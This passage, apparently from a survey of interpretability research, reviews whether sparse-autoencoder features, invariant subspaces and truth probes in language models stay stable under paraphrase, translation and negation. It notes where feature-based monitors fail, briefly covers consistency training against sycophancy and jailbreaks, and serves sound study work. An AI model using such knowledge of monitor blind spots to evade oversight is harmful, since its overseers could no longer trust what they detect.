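Swapping the values of shared features between languages usually disrupted the next-token prediction less when the values came from the same problem than when they came from a different problem (12 of 14 comparisons) or were shuffled (13 of 14). This is the study's best evidence that some shared features carry content specific to a problem.

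The Gemma results show why a high overlap can mislead. With the ordinary autoencoder, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same one at the layer tested. Features active for nearly every problem look invariant across languages but can't distinguish one problem from another. This is a mild form of the trivial collapse that Dasgupta and colleagues warn about.

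The autoencoders trained with a reward for similarity across languages reduced the disruption per shared feature at 39 of the 78 layers, including all 25 in the Qwen models and none of the 16 in Gemma. However, the main test gave the autoencoders unstandardized hidden states, although they had learned from standardized ones. When the researchers repeated the swap with standardized states at six layers, the result reversed at three, all in Llama or Phi-3 Mini.

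Nine of the most consistently shared features, when examined more closely, had little to do with mathematics. Six responded to full stops or colons where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. One responded to the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish, and two marked the start of a step or a change of format. The researchers had chosen features that were active at the last token before the answer, which favoured features of this kind. Features for the arithmetic itself could exist earlier in the text. The nine features are invariant across languages, but a monitor built on them could detect only that an answer was coming and not whether it was right.

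### "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to disprove claims that particular features represent reasoning. Researchers often make this claim when a feature is more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but the feature may respond only to stock words common in such solutions, such as "wait" and "let".

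The paper gives a mathematical reason why sparsity might favour such cues. Suppose a hidden state contains a cue of size 1 along one direction, plus reasoning content of total length 1 spread over 100 other directions, or about 0.1 on each. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the usual sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. With a shrinkage of 0.2, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. By the paper's theorem, at most about 5% of the reasoning content's squared length survives on average. Real autoencoders learn their directions during training, so this shows only how the problem could arise.

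Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, across six models. For each combination, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into web text, for example as three single tokens or one three-token phrase.

Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main results, 23–66% of the features showed large effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Each feature's classification used the insertion method that affected it most strongly, which makes a positive result more likely.

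Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the remaining features a harder test. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the content but lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

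The paraphrases directly test single features for invariance, and they reveal under-invariance, meaning that the feature does not activate even though the reasoning is still there. A diagnostic tool that relied on such a feature would miss the same behaviour when a model phrased it differently.

The test is severe, however. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and the main results include no positive control (a feature already known to be sound, which should pass), so it is hard to tell how many good features the procedure would also reject. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations, and reasoning could still be readable from many features together.

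### Dictionaries that change with the training data

A description of a feature is less useful if the feature disappears when someone trains the dictionary again. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on hidden states from three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens. They compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million.

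An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for adding it back during reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues matched the features of two dictionaries separately by each kind of direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings picked the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the results for two types of autoencoder were:

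| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The smaller dictionaries still reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the reference. Much less data may therefore be enough for uses that depend on the dictionary as a whole. However, good reconstruction does not guarantee that a given feature also appears in another dictionary.

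Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, but they also summarize earlier work that varied only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in subspaces that recurred across seeds. As in the rotation problem, the subspace is reproducible but its axes differ from run to run.

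Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features. But their proof assumes that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, which is itself in doubt.

### Has any feature's description held up?

In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. Ghosh and colleagues tested two sets of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries this way, and the average score was between 0.70 and 0.74 at every amount of data. The descriptions were therefore informative but often wrong, and the test did not include paraphrases.

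A feature's description also may not fit the matching feature in another dictionary. In one moderately similar pair, the small dictionary's feature was described as responding to medical words, especially about cancer, and the reference dictionary's feature as responding to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both descriptions were of comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". These examples are hand-picked, but the second pair shows that a readable feature can recur across dictionaries.

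That feature would not meet Dasgupta and colleagues' definition of invariance, though. If its description is right, the feature should be active for "Alice is taller than Bob" but inactive for "Alice exceeds Bob in height", which means the same thing. A feature can thus have a reliable description because it follows wording closely. The invariant atoms were trained to ignore wording, but Ahtesham and Zhong do not say what any individual atom means.

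A researcher could test an atom in a similar way: describe it from the edits that activate it most, then predict which edits in new groups will activate it and check that rewordings do not. None of the four studies reports a feature that has passed both parts of such a test.

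## Interventions: swapping, steering and training

Measuring a model's hidden states shows what information they carry, but not whether the model uses it. A barometer needle falls before a storm, but pushing it down does not bring rain. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

Researchers intervene in three main ways. Swapping replaces part of one sentence's hidden state with the same part of another's. Steering adds or removes a chosen direction in the hidden state. Training changes the model's weights to make its hidden states or answers more stable.

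### One swap, step by step

Suppose the anchor is "What is the official language of France?" and the sentence that supplies the new part, or donor, is "What is the national currency of France?" Dasgupta and colleagues carry out a swap as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer.
2. Split each hidden state into its projection on the invariant subspace and its nuisance component.
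3. Combine the donor's projection with the anchor's nuisance component.
4. Put the result in place of the anchor's hidden state at that layer, and run the remaining layers.
5. Calculate the KL divergence between the original and the new next-token probabilities.

If h_a is the anchor's hidden state and h_d is the donor's, swapping the invariant component gives the new state h_a + UUᵀ(h_d − h_a). For example, if hidden states had three axes and only the first were invariant, an anchor at (2, 5, 1) and a donor at (6, 1, 3) would give (6, 5, 1). Swapping the nuisance component instead would give (2, 1, 3).

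The swap changes only the last token's hidden state. The hidden states of all earlier tokens still come from the anchor, and later layers can use them to restore some of the original meaning. A swap at layer 3 leaves more layers for this repair than a swap near the end. Effects could therefore grow with depth even if the subspace were equally important at every layer.

KL divergence also measures only the size of a change. A swap that makes the model describe the euro can score the same as one that makes it produce nonsense, which is a real possibility because the combined state may be unlike any the model normally produces. The first token after a question mark is often a line break or a word such as "The", so a change in the next token doesn't necessarily mean the answer has changed.

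### What the swaps found

Dasgupta and colleagues tested donors that were not used to find the subspace and averaged the results over four layers. The table gives the range over nine models. The last column shows what each result would mean if one token had a probability of 0.9 before the swap and all other tokens shared the rest.

| Part swapped | Donor | KL divergence | 0.9 would fall to about |
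|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Rewording | 0.034–0.052 | 0.8 |
| Invariant | Different meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.5 |
| Invariant | Unrelated group | 0.974–0.991 | 0.24 |
| Nuisance | Rewording | 0.118–0.149 | 0.7 |
| Nuisance | Different meaning, same group | 0.109–0.138 | 0.7 |
| Nuisance | Unrelated group | 0.014–0.105 | 0.71–0.84 |

The first three rows fit the theory. Swapping in the invariant part from a rewording of the same sentence barely changes the prediction, while swapping it in from a sentence with a different meaning changes the prediction eight to ten times as much.

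The fourth row shows that, in every model, exchanging the nuisance component between two rewordings had about three times the effect of exchanging the invariant part. This swap should have hardly mattered if the nuisance component held only irrelevant wording. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the component probably keeps some of the meaning.

This result suggests that when rewording changes a model's prediction, most of the influence passes through the component that the method sets aside. In robustness testing, a monitor of the invariant projection would miss that influence.

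Even more surprisingly, the last row shows that an unrelated sentence's nuisance component disturbed the prediction less than a rewording's did in all nine models. By another measure, the average squared change in token scores, the effect was typically more than 20 times smaller. It should have been at least as large, because an unrelated sentence differs from the anchor in wording as well as meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues do not explain the difference, but donors from other groups may have happened to share the anchor's sentence form, while rewordings often turned a question into a command.

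The average effect of 0.36 reported for donors with a different meaning in Llama is also puzzling. Half of each group's changes of meaning are hard changes, which switch to another topic. If those donors had the same effect as donors from unrelated groups, about 0.98, the soft changes would need to average about −0.26, but KL divergence can't be negative. Either the swaps left out the hard changes, or a switch of topic within a group has a much weaker effect than a sentence from another group.

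Using only the leading direction gave almost the same results as using ten or 32. This fits the argument in the geometry section that at most ten of the 32 directions can have positive eigenvalues. A single direction can show how far a sentence has moved from the anchor's meaning, but little about which of many meanings the sentence now has.

### How much of the contrast comes from choosing the directions?

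Because of how the eigenvalue method selects directions, swapping with a rewording makes a smaller edit than swapping with a text that has a different meaning. Larger edits usually change predictions more, whatever their direction.

For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length, so an edit three times as long has about nine times the effect. In Llama, the invariant swap gave a KL divergence of 0.040 with a rewording and 0.360 with a different meaning, a ratio of nine. Length alone could produce the whole contrast if changes of meaning moved the projection three times as far as rewordings did. The approximation is rough for divergences as large as 0.36, but it suggests that a modest difference in length would be enough.

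The test is only partly circular, because the donors were new sentences. Held-out rewordings had little effect, which is evidence that some stability carries over to new sentences within a group. It is weaker evidence that the model uses these directions to represent meaning.

A better control would stretch the difference between the anchor's and a rewording's projections until it was as long as the difference caused by a change of meaning, then compare the effects of the two swaps. A random edit of the same length would be another useful comparison. If the change of meaning still had a much larger effect, length could not explain it.

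The ninefold contrast in KL divergence does not hold for every reasonable measure. By the average squared change in token scores, the invariant swap had only a little over twice as much effect with a different meaning as with a rewording. KL divergence is probably more relevant, because the squared change includes shifts shared by all tokens, which leave the probabilities unchanged.

#### Conflicting values at the same layer

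Results for individual layers vary widely between the tables in the paper's appendix. One table reports the effects of swaps over all 1,400 groups, with confidence intervals. Another belongs to the comparison of last-token and averaged hidden states from the geometry section. Both include last-token swaps of the invariant component at layer 3:

| Model | KL divergence, table with confidence intervals | KL divergence, comparison of vectors |
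|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0103 | 0.0009 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1834 | 0.0018 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1414 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0836 | 0.0004 |

The second column reports results for donors with a different meaning, while the first does not specify its donors. Unrelated donors would raise the values, but in the main results they had only two to three times the effect of related ones, which is far too little to explain the 100- to 300-fold differences in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The confidence intervals do not explain them either. Mistral's margin is only 0.001, and it covers how much the average might vary with the choice of groups, not differences in procedure.

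The trend with depth is also unclear. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the effect of swapping in a different meaning rises consistently with depth in every model, but in the table with confidence intervals, it falls for InternLM2 from 0.164 at layer 3 to 0.106 at layer 5 and 0.037 at layer 8.

A separate test used 200 questions that require combining two facts. In one example, the anchor is that Maya lives in Brookfield and Brookfield is in Canada, while in the donor with a different meaning, Brookfield is in France. Averaged over the models, swapping the invariant component at layer 3 gave 0.353 and swapping the nuisance component gave 0.064. The invariant component again gave the higher value, though 0.353 is larger than any value in the table above. Its advantage in swaps seems fairly general, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

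### Removing and adding atoms

Ahtesham and Zhong designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They measure whether an edit moves the prediction towards a specific target, and compare that edit with others of the same length.

The experiment used 500 held-out pairs, each with an anchor and a sentence that changes its meaning. For each pair, the learned encoder represented the displacement from the anchor's hidden state to the changed sentence's as a weighted sum of up to 32 atoms. Deletion subtracts this sum from the changed sentence's state, which should make the model predict what it predicts for the anchor. Injection adds the sum to the anchor's state, which should make the model predict what it predicts for the changed sentence.

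The score is

R = 1 − KL(target ‖ after) / KL(target ‖ before).

If the divergence from the target is 0.40 before the edit and 0.30 after it, R is 0.25, because the edit removed a quarter of the divergence. A score of 1 would mean that the edit removed all of it, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means that the prediction moved away from the target. Ahtesham and Zhong calculated the divergence over the target's 100 most probable tokens and dropped pairs with unusually large or small initial divergence, leaving about 450 pairs.

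There were two controls. One used atoms that were not part of the description, scaled to give an edit of the same length. The other kept the right atoms but shuffled their weights and flipped some of the signs. The median scores were:

| Model | Deletion | Injection | Deletion, other atoms | Deletion, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.099 | 0.141 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
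| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.084 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.177 | 0.152 | 0.003 | −0.004 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| DeepSeek MoE 16B | 0.290 | 0.284 | 0.002 | −0.013 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.169 | 0.145 | −0.007 | −0.003 |

The controls show that the edit's length alone does not explain the effect. Deleting only the most important atom gave median scores of 0.005 to 0.031, and the score rose with each larger set of atoms tested.

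The controls don't establish that invariant atoms are special. The weighted sum approximates the real displacement between the two hidden states, so adding it moves the anchor's state towards the other sentence's state, and it would be surprising if the prediction didn't shift with it. The control edits move the state in other directions. Any set of directions that reconstructs the displacement equally well might pass the same test, including the unselective reconstruction-only frames from the previous section.

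The differences between models also fit this pattern: how strongly a frame separates meaning from wording seems to be distinct from how strongly it influences predictions. Of the seven models, DeepSeek had the least selective atoms and the largest effects, while GLM had the most selective atoms and the smallest effect of deletion. Local reweighting made the atoms more selective on familiar groups but lowered the effects of both deletion and injection in every model.

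Making the same edit with PCA directions would show what the atoms contribute. Injecting the encoder's description of a rewording would test invariance directly, since the prediction should not change.

The effects are also modest and uneven. Typical edits removed 7–29% of the divergence. Transferring the whole displacement would provide a useful upper reference point, since even that might not remove all the divergence while the earlier tokens stay unchanged. In Falcon, the average score for deletion was negative although the median was 0.169. This can happen because R can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If the divergence rises from 0.02 to 0.10, R is −4, and a few such cases can make the average negative despite many small successes. An edit that works for the typical pair may therefore still push some predictions far from their target, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain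 or correct a particular answer.

### A known circuit under new wording

The studies described so far look for invariance in parts of the model whose function is not known in advance. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) instead starts from a mechanism that earlier researchers had already identified in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The task is to continue sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A small set of attention heads, called a circuit, is mostly responsible for the model's performance on this task.

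To measure a head's contribution, Munigety ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the names and copied the head's output from the first run into the second. The score is the share of the difference between the runs that this removes. One head in layer 9 scored 1.02, which is essentially all of the difference. A head in layer 10 scored −0.54, meaning that copying its output made the difference larger.

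Munigety also trained a sparse autoencoder on the last token's hidden state at layer 9. For each of the 16 names, it had at least one feature that was far more active when that person was the recipient than when they were the giver. The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in token scores, started at about 3.7. Removing one such feature lowered it by 0.67 on average, which roughly halves the odds in favour of the right name. With 15 features removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts, so although the features contributed to the answer, the model had other ways to reach it.

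The next step was to change the prompts in three ways. The first change used new places and objects, the second used new names, and the third used a new sentence frame: "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to". For the changes of objects and frame, the results were:

| Prompts | Preference for the right name | Share restored by the main head | Drop after removing a feature |
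|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.73 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 3.47 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| New frame | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The circuit worked almost unchanged. The features remained active under the new frame, at 27–44 units compared with 28–52 before, but removing them had less than half the effect. The resulting drop shrank from 0.85 to 0.08 for the name Sid, but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary.

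A feature's activation can therefore be stable even when its influence on the answer is not. Most measurements of invariance, including nuisance energy and the selectivity ratio, test only activation. A tool that uses a feature to flag when a concept is present may still work when the wording changes, while a tool that edits the same feature to explain or correct the answer does not.

The size of the fall is less certain than it appears in the table. In an earlier experiment with the same ten features and the original frame, the average drop was about 0.65, and Sid's was 0.34. Relative to that experiment, the new frame reduced the effect by about a third. More selective features also tended to have smaller effects in the earlier experiment, with a correlation of −0.56, but with ten features a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

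When the prompts used new names, the model still solved the task, but none of the ten features was the most active one for any of the eight names. Three other features were the most active instead, one of them for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A researcher who had labelled the original ten as the model's way of representing recipients would have had an incomplete list. The analysis did not apply to names such as Bartholomew, which GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

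Finally, Munigety used the features as monitors, and they had an AUROC of 1.00 with the original wording, new objects and the new frame. This is weak evidence that they can detect failures. The task was to distinguish prompts in which a person was the recipient from prompts that did not contain that person's name, so the monitors only had to detect names. GPT-2 also made hardly any errors that they could have detected, and none on the original prompts in the sample. The paper's estimate that a monitor could cut the cost of errors by 99% depends on assumed costs and an assumed error rate of 2%.

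### Steering a model towards stable reasoning

If some directions are more stable than others, restricting a model to them might make its answers more consistent. *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (Malarkkan, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tries this on models that reason without writing down their steps. Such a model passes a hidden state back to itself several times before it answers, computing hᵗ = f(hᵗ⁻¹) at each step, where hᵗ is the state after step t. Reasoning this way saves tokens, but small disturbances can carry over from one step to the next.

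*Efficient Post-Training Refinement of Latent Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two weaknesses of latent reasoning, using a model called Coconut: the sequence of hidden states may drift or collapse, and nothing corrects it when it does. The paper's method corrects the hidden states without further training. Methods of this type compare a stronger and a weaker saved version of a model and push the hidden state in the direction of the difference.

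Malarkkan and colleagues report that these corrections are themselves fragile. They depend on the settings, on which two versions serve as references, and on the wording of the input. Their alternative, Trajectory-Invariant Latent Refinement (TILR), has three steps:

1. Collect the differences between the stronger and the weaker version over a set of sample inputs, and find a few directions that account for most of them.
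2. For a new input, calculate the usual correction and keep only its projection onto those directions.
3. Scale the correction by how well it lines up with them. If it lines up poorly, leave the model's hidden state almost unchanged.

If a correction has a length of 10 and its projection has a length of 9, the projection accounts for 81% of the squared length, and a large correction seems reasonable. If the projection has a length of only 2, it accounts for 4%, and the method should make little or no correction.

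These directions are invariant in a different sense from those Dasgupta and colleagues look for. TILR searches for directions that separate good from poor reasoning across many inputs, and it does not require pairs of paraphrases. Any gain in consistency when inputs are reworded is therefore a result of the method, not a criterion for choosing the directions.

Malarkkan and colleagues report that, on Coconut, their method gave 11.4% better agreement between answers to paraphrases, and about 30% less variation in the sequence of hidden states than with existing corrections. Accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks remained competitive. An earlier version of the paper, *Invariant Reasoning Directions in Latent Trajectories of Language Models*, reported consistency about 10% higher and variation up to 50% lower. The 11.4% gain could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. From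 a starting point of 70%, agreement would rise to 78% in the first case and 81.4% in the second.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Ordinary corrections can add variation, and TILR switches its correction off when the correction looks unreliable. A method that corrected less often would look more stable than the older methods even if its chosen directions were useless. Comparisons with the unmodified model and with a version that makes corrections of the same size along random directions are more informative.

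Competitive accuracy is some evidence against over-invariance, because a model that ignored the details of its questions would do badly on reasoning problems. But benchmarks rarely include two nearly identical problems with different answers, so a model could become slightly less sensitive to a changed number or an added "not" without its average score visibly dropping.

### Training for consistency

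Steering leaves the model's weights alone. Training can change how the model encodes wording, how later layers use it, or both.

Fu and Barez's method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, trains a model on difficult rewordings without writing them out. It alternates between two loops. The inner loop searches for a change to the model's internal representation of a prompt that makes the model perform as badly as possible, under a penalty meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. The outer loop adjusts the model's weights so that it responds well despite the change.

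The advantage is that the inner loop can search for the worst case instead of relying on paraphrases that a language model writes. Fu and Barez compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on RobustAlpaca, a set of instructions with several paraphrases each. They measured the win rate, or how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, under the worst wording of each instruction. The method raised this win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model.

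These gains are small. The penalty that preserves meaning is crucial because a change in representation space has no words that a person could read and check. If the inner loop turns "the official language" into something closer to "the most widely spoken language", the outer loop trains the model to give the same answer to both. Jacobsen found this danger in image classifiers, and we can't detect it from a higher score on the worst paraphrase.

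Activation consistency training, introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), works on hidden states more directly. The model receives a plain prompt and a version with added text that should not matter, such as a user's mistaken opinion about the answer. Training then penalizes the distance between the hidden states that the two versions produce for the tokens they share. The states for the plain prompt serve as a fixed target, which prevents the model from reducing the penalty by making all its hidden states alike.

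The main comparison is between training hidden states directly and training on outputs, which teaches the model to respond to the altered prompt as it did to the plain one. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but training on outputs was better at preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The method would need adapting for paraphrases, because two wordings may have few tokens in common. One could match only the last token's state. The choice of examples would again determine what the model learns to ignore. A model answering a medical question should ignore "I think the answer is penicillin" but not "I am allergic to penicillin". Training it to ignore both would make its answers consistent but dangerous, because it would disregard the allergy.

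### Would a successful treatment reveal the cause?

A method that makes answers more consistent does not show why they were inconsistent, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

Suppose training on hidden states raises agreement between a model's answers to paraphrases from 80% to 90%. The two wordings may now produce more similar hidden states. Alternatively, the states may differ as much as before, but later layers may have become less sensitive to the difference. Or the model may only have become more confident, which would improve consistency even if it handled wording no better. If it gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a small disturbance can reverse their order, but the same disturbance would not reverse 0.8 and 0.2.

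A successful intervention would at least show that changing the targeted part of the model is enough to reduce the problem. A successful edit at one layer would also show that the model's answer can still be changed at that layer. Comparing the intervention with equally strong edits or training in unrelated directions would test whether the targeted directions matter.

Swaps could test more directly why a model's answer changes when a question is reworded. One would collect pairs of wordings that get different answers, for example "French" for the first and "French and Breton" for the second. Replacing only the second prompt's nuisance component with the first's might restore "French". If so, the difference in that component is enough to account for the change at that layer. If only swapping the invariant component restores the answer, the model has probably encoded the two wordings as different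 questions. The studies above can't distinguish these cases because they average over all prompts, not just those where the answer changed. Researchers have used related swaps to predict errors, which a later section covers.

The same swaps could be repeated after consistency training. If the nuisance components still differ but swapping them no longer changes the answer, the model has learned to ignore them. A matching set of questions with different meanings would test whether training also made the model less sensitive to meaning. If it did not, swapping in the invariant component from a question about France's currency should move the answer towards "the euro" as strongly as it did before training.

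## Transfer tests: whether internal directions survive a change of distribution

A diagnostic tool has to work on inputs that its makers did not have when they built it. Most of the tests so far used new sentences of the same kind as those used to find the directions. Transfer tests change the kind of input, for example from plain statements to negated ones or from short prompts to long documents. Most of this work concerns probes rather than invariant subspaces, but in both cases a direction chosen on one set of inputs may not represent the same thing on another.

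### Two kinds of test

A fixed-probe test trains a probe on one distribution and applies it unchanged to another, which shows whether the probe transfers. A retrained-probe test trains a new probe on the shifted inputs and evaluates it on more inputs of that kind, which shows whether the information is still there in a form that the probe can read. A fixed probe can fail where a retrained one succeeds, because the model may still represent the information but along a different direction.

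The two tests can give different results on the same shift:

| Fixed probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The direction still separates the cases |
| Fails | Works | The information is there, but along another direction or with another cut-off |
| Fails | Fails | The information is missing, or this kind of probe can't read it |
| Works | Fails | The new training data were too few or too noisy |

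The fixed-probe test matters more than the retrained-probe test for a deployed monitor, because nobody can collect labelled examples of every future shift. Success in a retrained-probe test is also weak evidence of invariance, since the new probe can use a different direction.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

The best-studied case is the truth direction, which separates a model's hidden states for true statements from those for false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran fixed-probe tests at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of which are true. Other datasets contain negations of such statements, pairs of them joined together, counts of the cities in a list that are in a given country, or sums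 such as "37 + 15 = 52".

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on the simple statements classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they scored the false statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

A probe with an AUROC near 0 still contains information, because reversing its scores would give an almost perfect ranking. But the user would have to know which inputs need the reversal.

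Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal with two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described in 2024. One separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated. The other separates them too, but its sign flips under negation. A small example shows how the two interact. Suppose that truth moves the hidden state by an amount g along the general direction and by p along the one that flips:

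| Statement | General direction | Direction that flips |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +g | +p |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −g | −p |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +g | −p |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −g | +p |

A simple probe trained on the first two statements weights each direction by how far apart they lie along it, so its score is g times the first coordinate plus p times the second. True affirmative statements score g² + p² and false ones −(g² + p²), while true negated statements score g² − p² and false ones p² − g². The probe therefore classifies every negated statement correctly if g is larger than p, and incorrectly if p is larger. If the two are equal, all negated statements score zero and the probe can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

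The measurements fit this account. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the one that flips.

In the table, the flipping direction is positive whenever the city and the country belong together. Early layers may therefore encode that Paris goes with France before they process the "not". A probe on those layers would appear to detect truth on affirmative statements while detecting familiar pairs.

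### Is the layer, the model or the probe to blame?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The number of topics on which the probes transferred rose with the general ability of the model:

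| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made almost no difference from the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards. The direction also came from the model's training rather than from fitting the probes. On one topic, the probes' AUROC was 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

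However, Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success by counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also tested only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements differed most relative to the spread within each class. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced at layer 12 in the instruct version, so a mixed result of four topics out of six would be expected there. The choice of layer was even less certain for Llama 2 7B, since only one topic produced a clear peak.

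Layer depth could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of ability. All four models in the later study, including one with only 2 billion parameters, showed strong transfer between simple, negated and joined statements. But the study covered only facts about cities, and its small models are newer than Llama 2, so the question remains open. Testing the older models at every layer would show whether they lack a general truth direction or develop one only in later layers.

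Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. When they retrained a nonlinear probe on negated statements, it separated true from false in Llama 3.1 8B as well as it had for the original statements. They conclude that earlier failures under negation came from the trained probe, not the model's representations.

The example above shows how this result can hold even if the direction changes. A probe trained only on negated statements would learn to subtract the flipping coordinate instead of adding it, and would classify those statements perfectly at every layer. The information is still there after negation, but a direction learned from affirmative statements may not work on negated ones. It is mostly a matter of wording whether we say that the model changed the direction or that the probe learned only one version of it.

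In either case, the remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The flipping coordinate then averages out to zero within both the true and the false class, so the probe has to rely on the general coordinate. This works only for changes the researchers anticipated. Poulis and colleagues mention a similar result from 2024, in which probes trained on a single task failed on others but transferred better after training on more than 40 datasets.

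### Does the information itself fade?

Haller and colleagues found that negation was the exception. They altered statements by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, using the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then retrained their probes on each altered version. In total, they used more than 2,000 probes across four datasets and ten models from four families.

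To compare such different changes, they measured the perplexity of each altered dataset, or how surprising its text is to the model. If a model gives every token of a text a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20. For one family of models with public training data, texts with high perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rare in that data.

On a set of simple true and false statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. AUROC also fell with rising perplexity on the three question-answering datasets and on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer did not guarantee a more robust representation. Translation, however, lowered AUROC markedly without raising perplexity.

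These results suggest that rewording can both rotate the truth direction and make truth harder to read, even for a probe trained on the new wording. But the alterations are a poor substitute for paraphrase, because heavy typing errors can make a name unreadable to a person too, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Haller and colleagues say that natural paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to generate reliably.

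Comparisons of how quickly different models degrade are less certain. The study compares them using a standardized slope of AUROC against perplexity. With a single predictor, if both variables are scaled to a standard deviation of one, the slope equals their correlation and cannot fall below −1. The reported slopes include −1.76 for exam questions in Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the study must have scaled the variables differently. Another comparison gives −0.53 for the same model, probe and exam dataset. The slopes may still be comparable within one chart, but not across charts.

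If the comparison between sizes holds, it runs against the pattern for negation. With the nonlinear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust model, although it had the best transfer in the tests by Bao and colleagues. Those tests measured whether a fixed direction still worked after a grammatical change, while the nonlinear probe result measures how well retrained probes perform under noise. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a retrained probe more ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. When Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether each statement was true, larger models were slightly more robust.

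### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues' tests on lists of cities show the difference between the two kinds of failure. A probe trained on claims about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") was nearly perfect on new claims of that kind, but its AUROC on claims about five cities was 0.57, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained some information about truth that the two-city probe did not detect.

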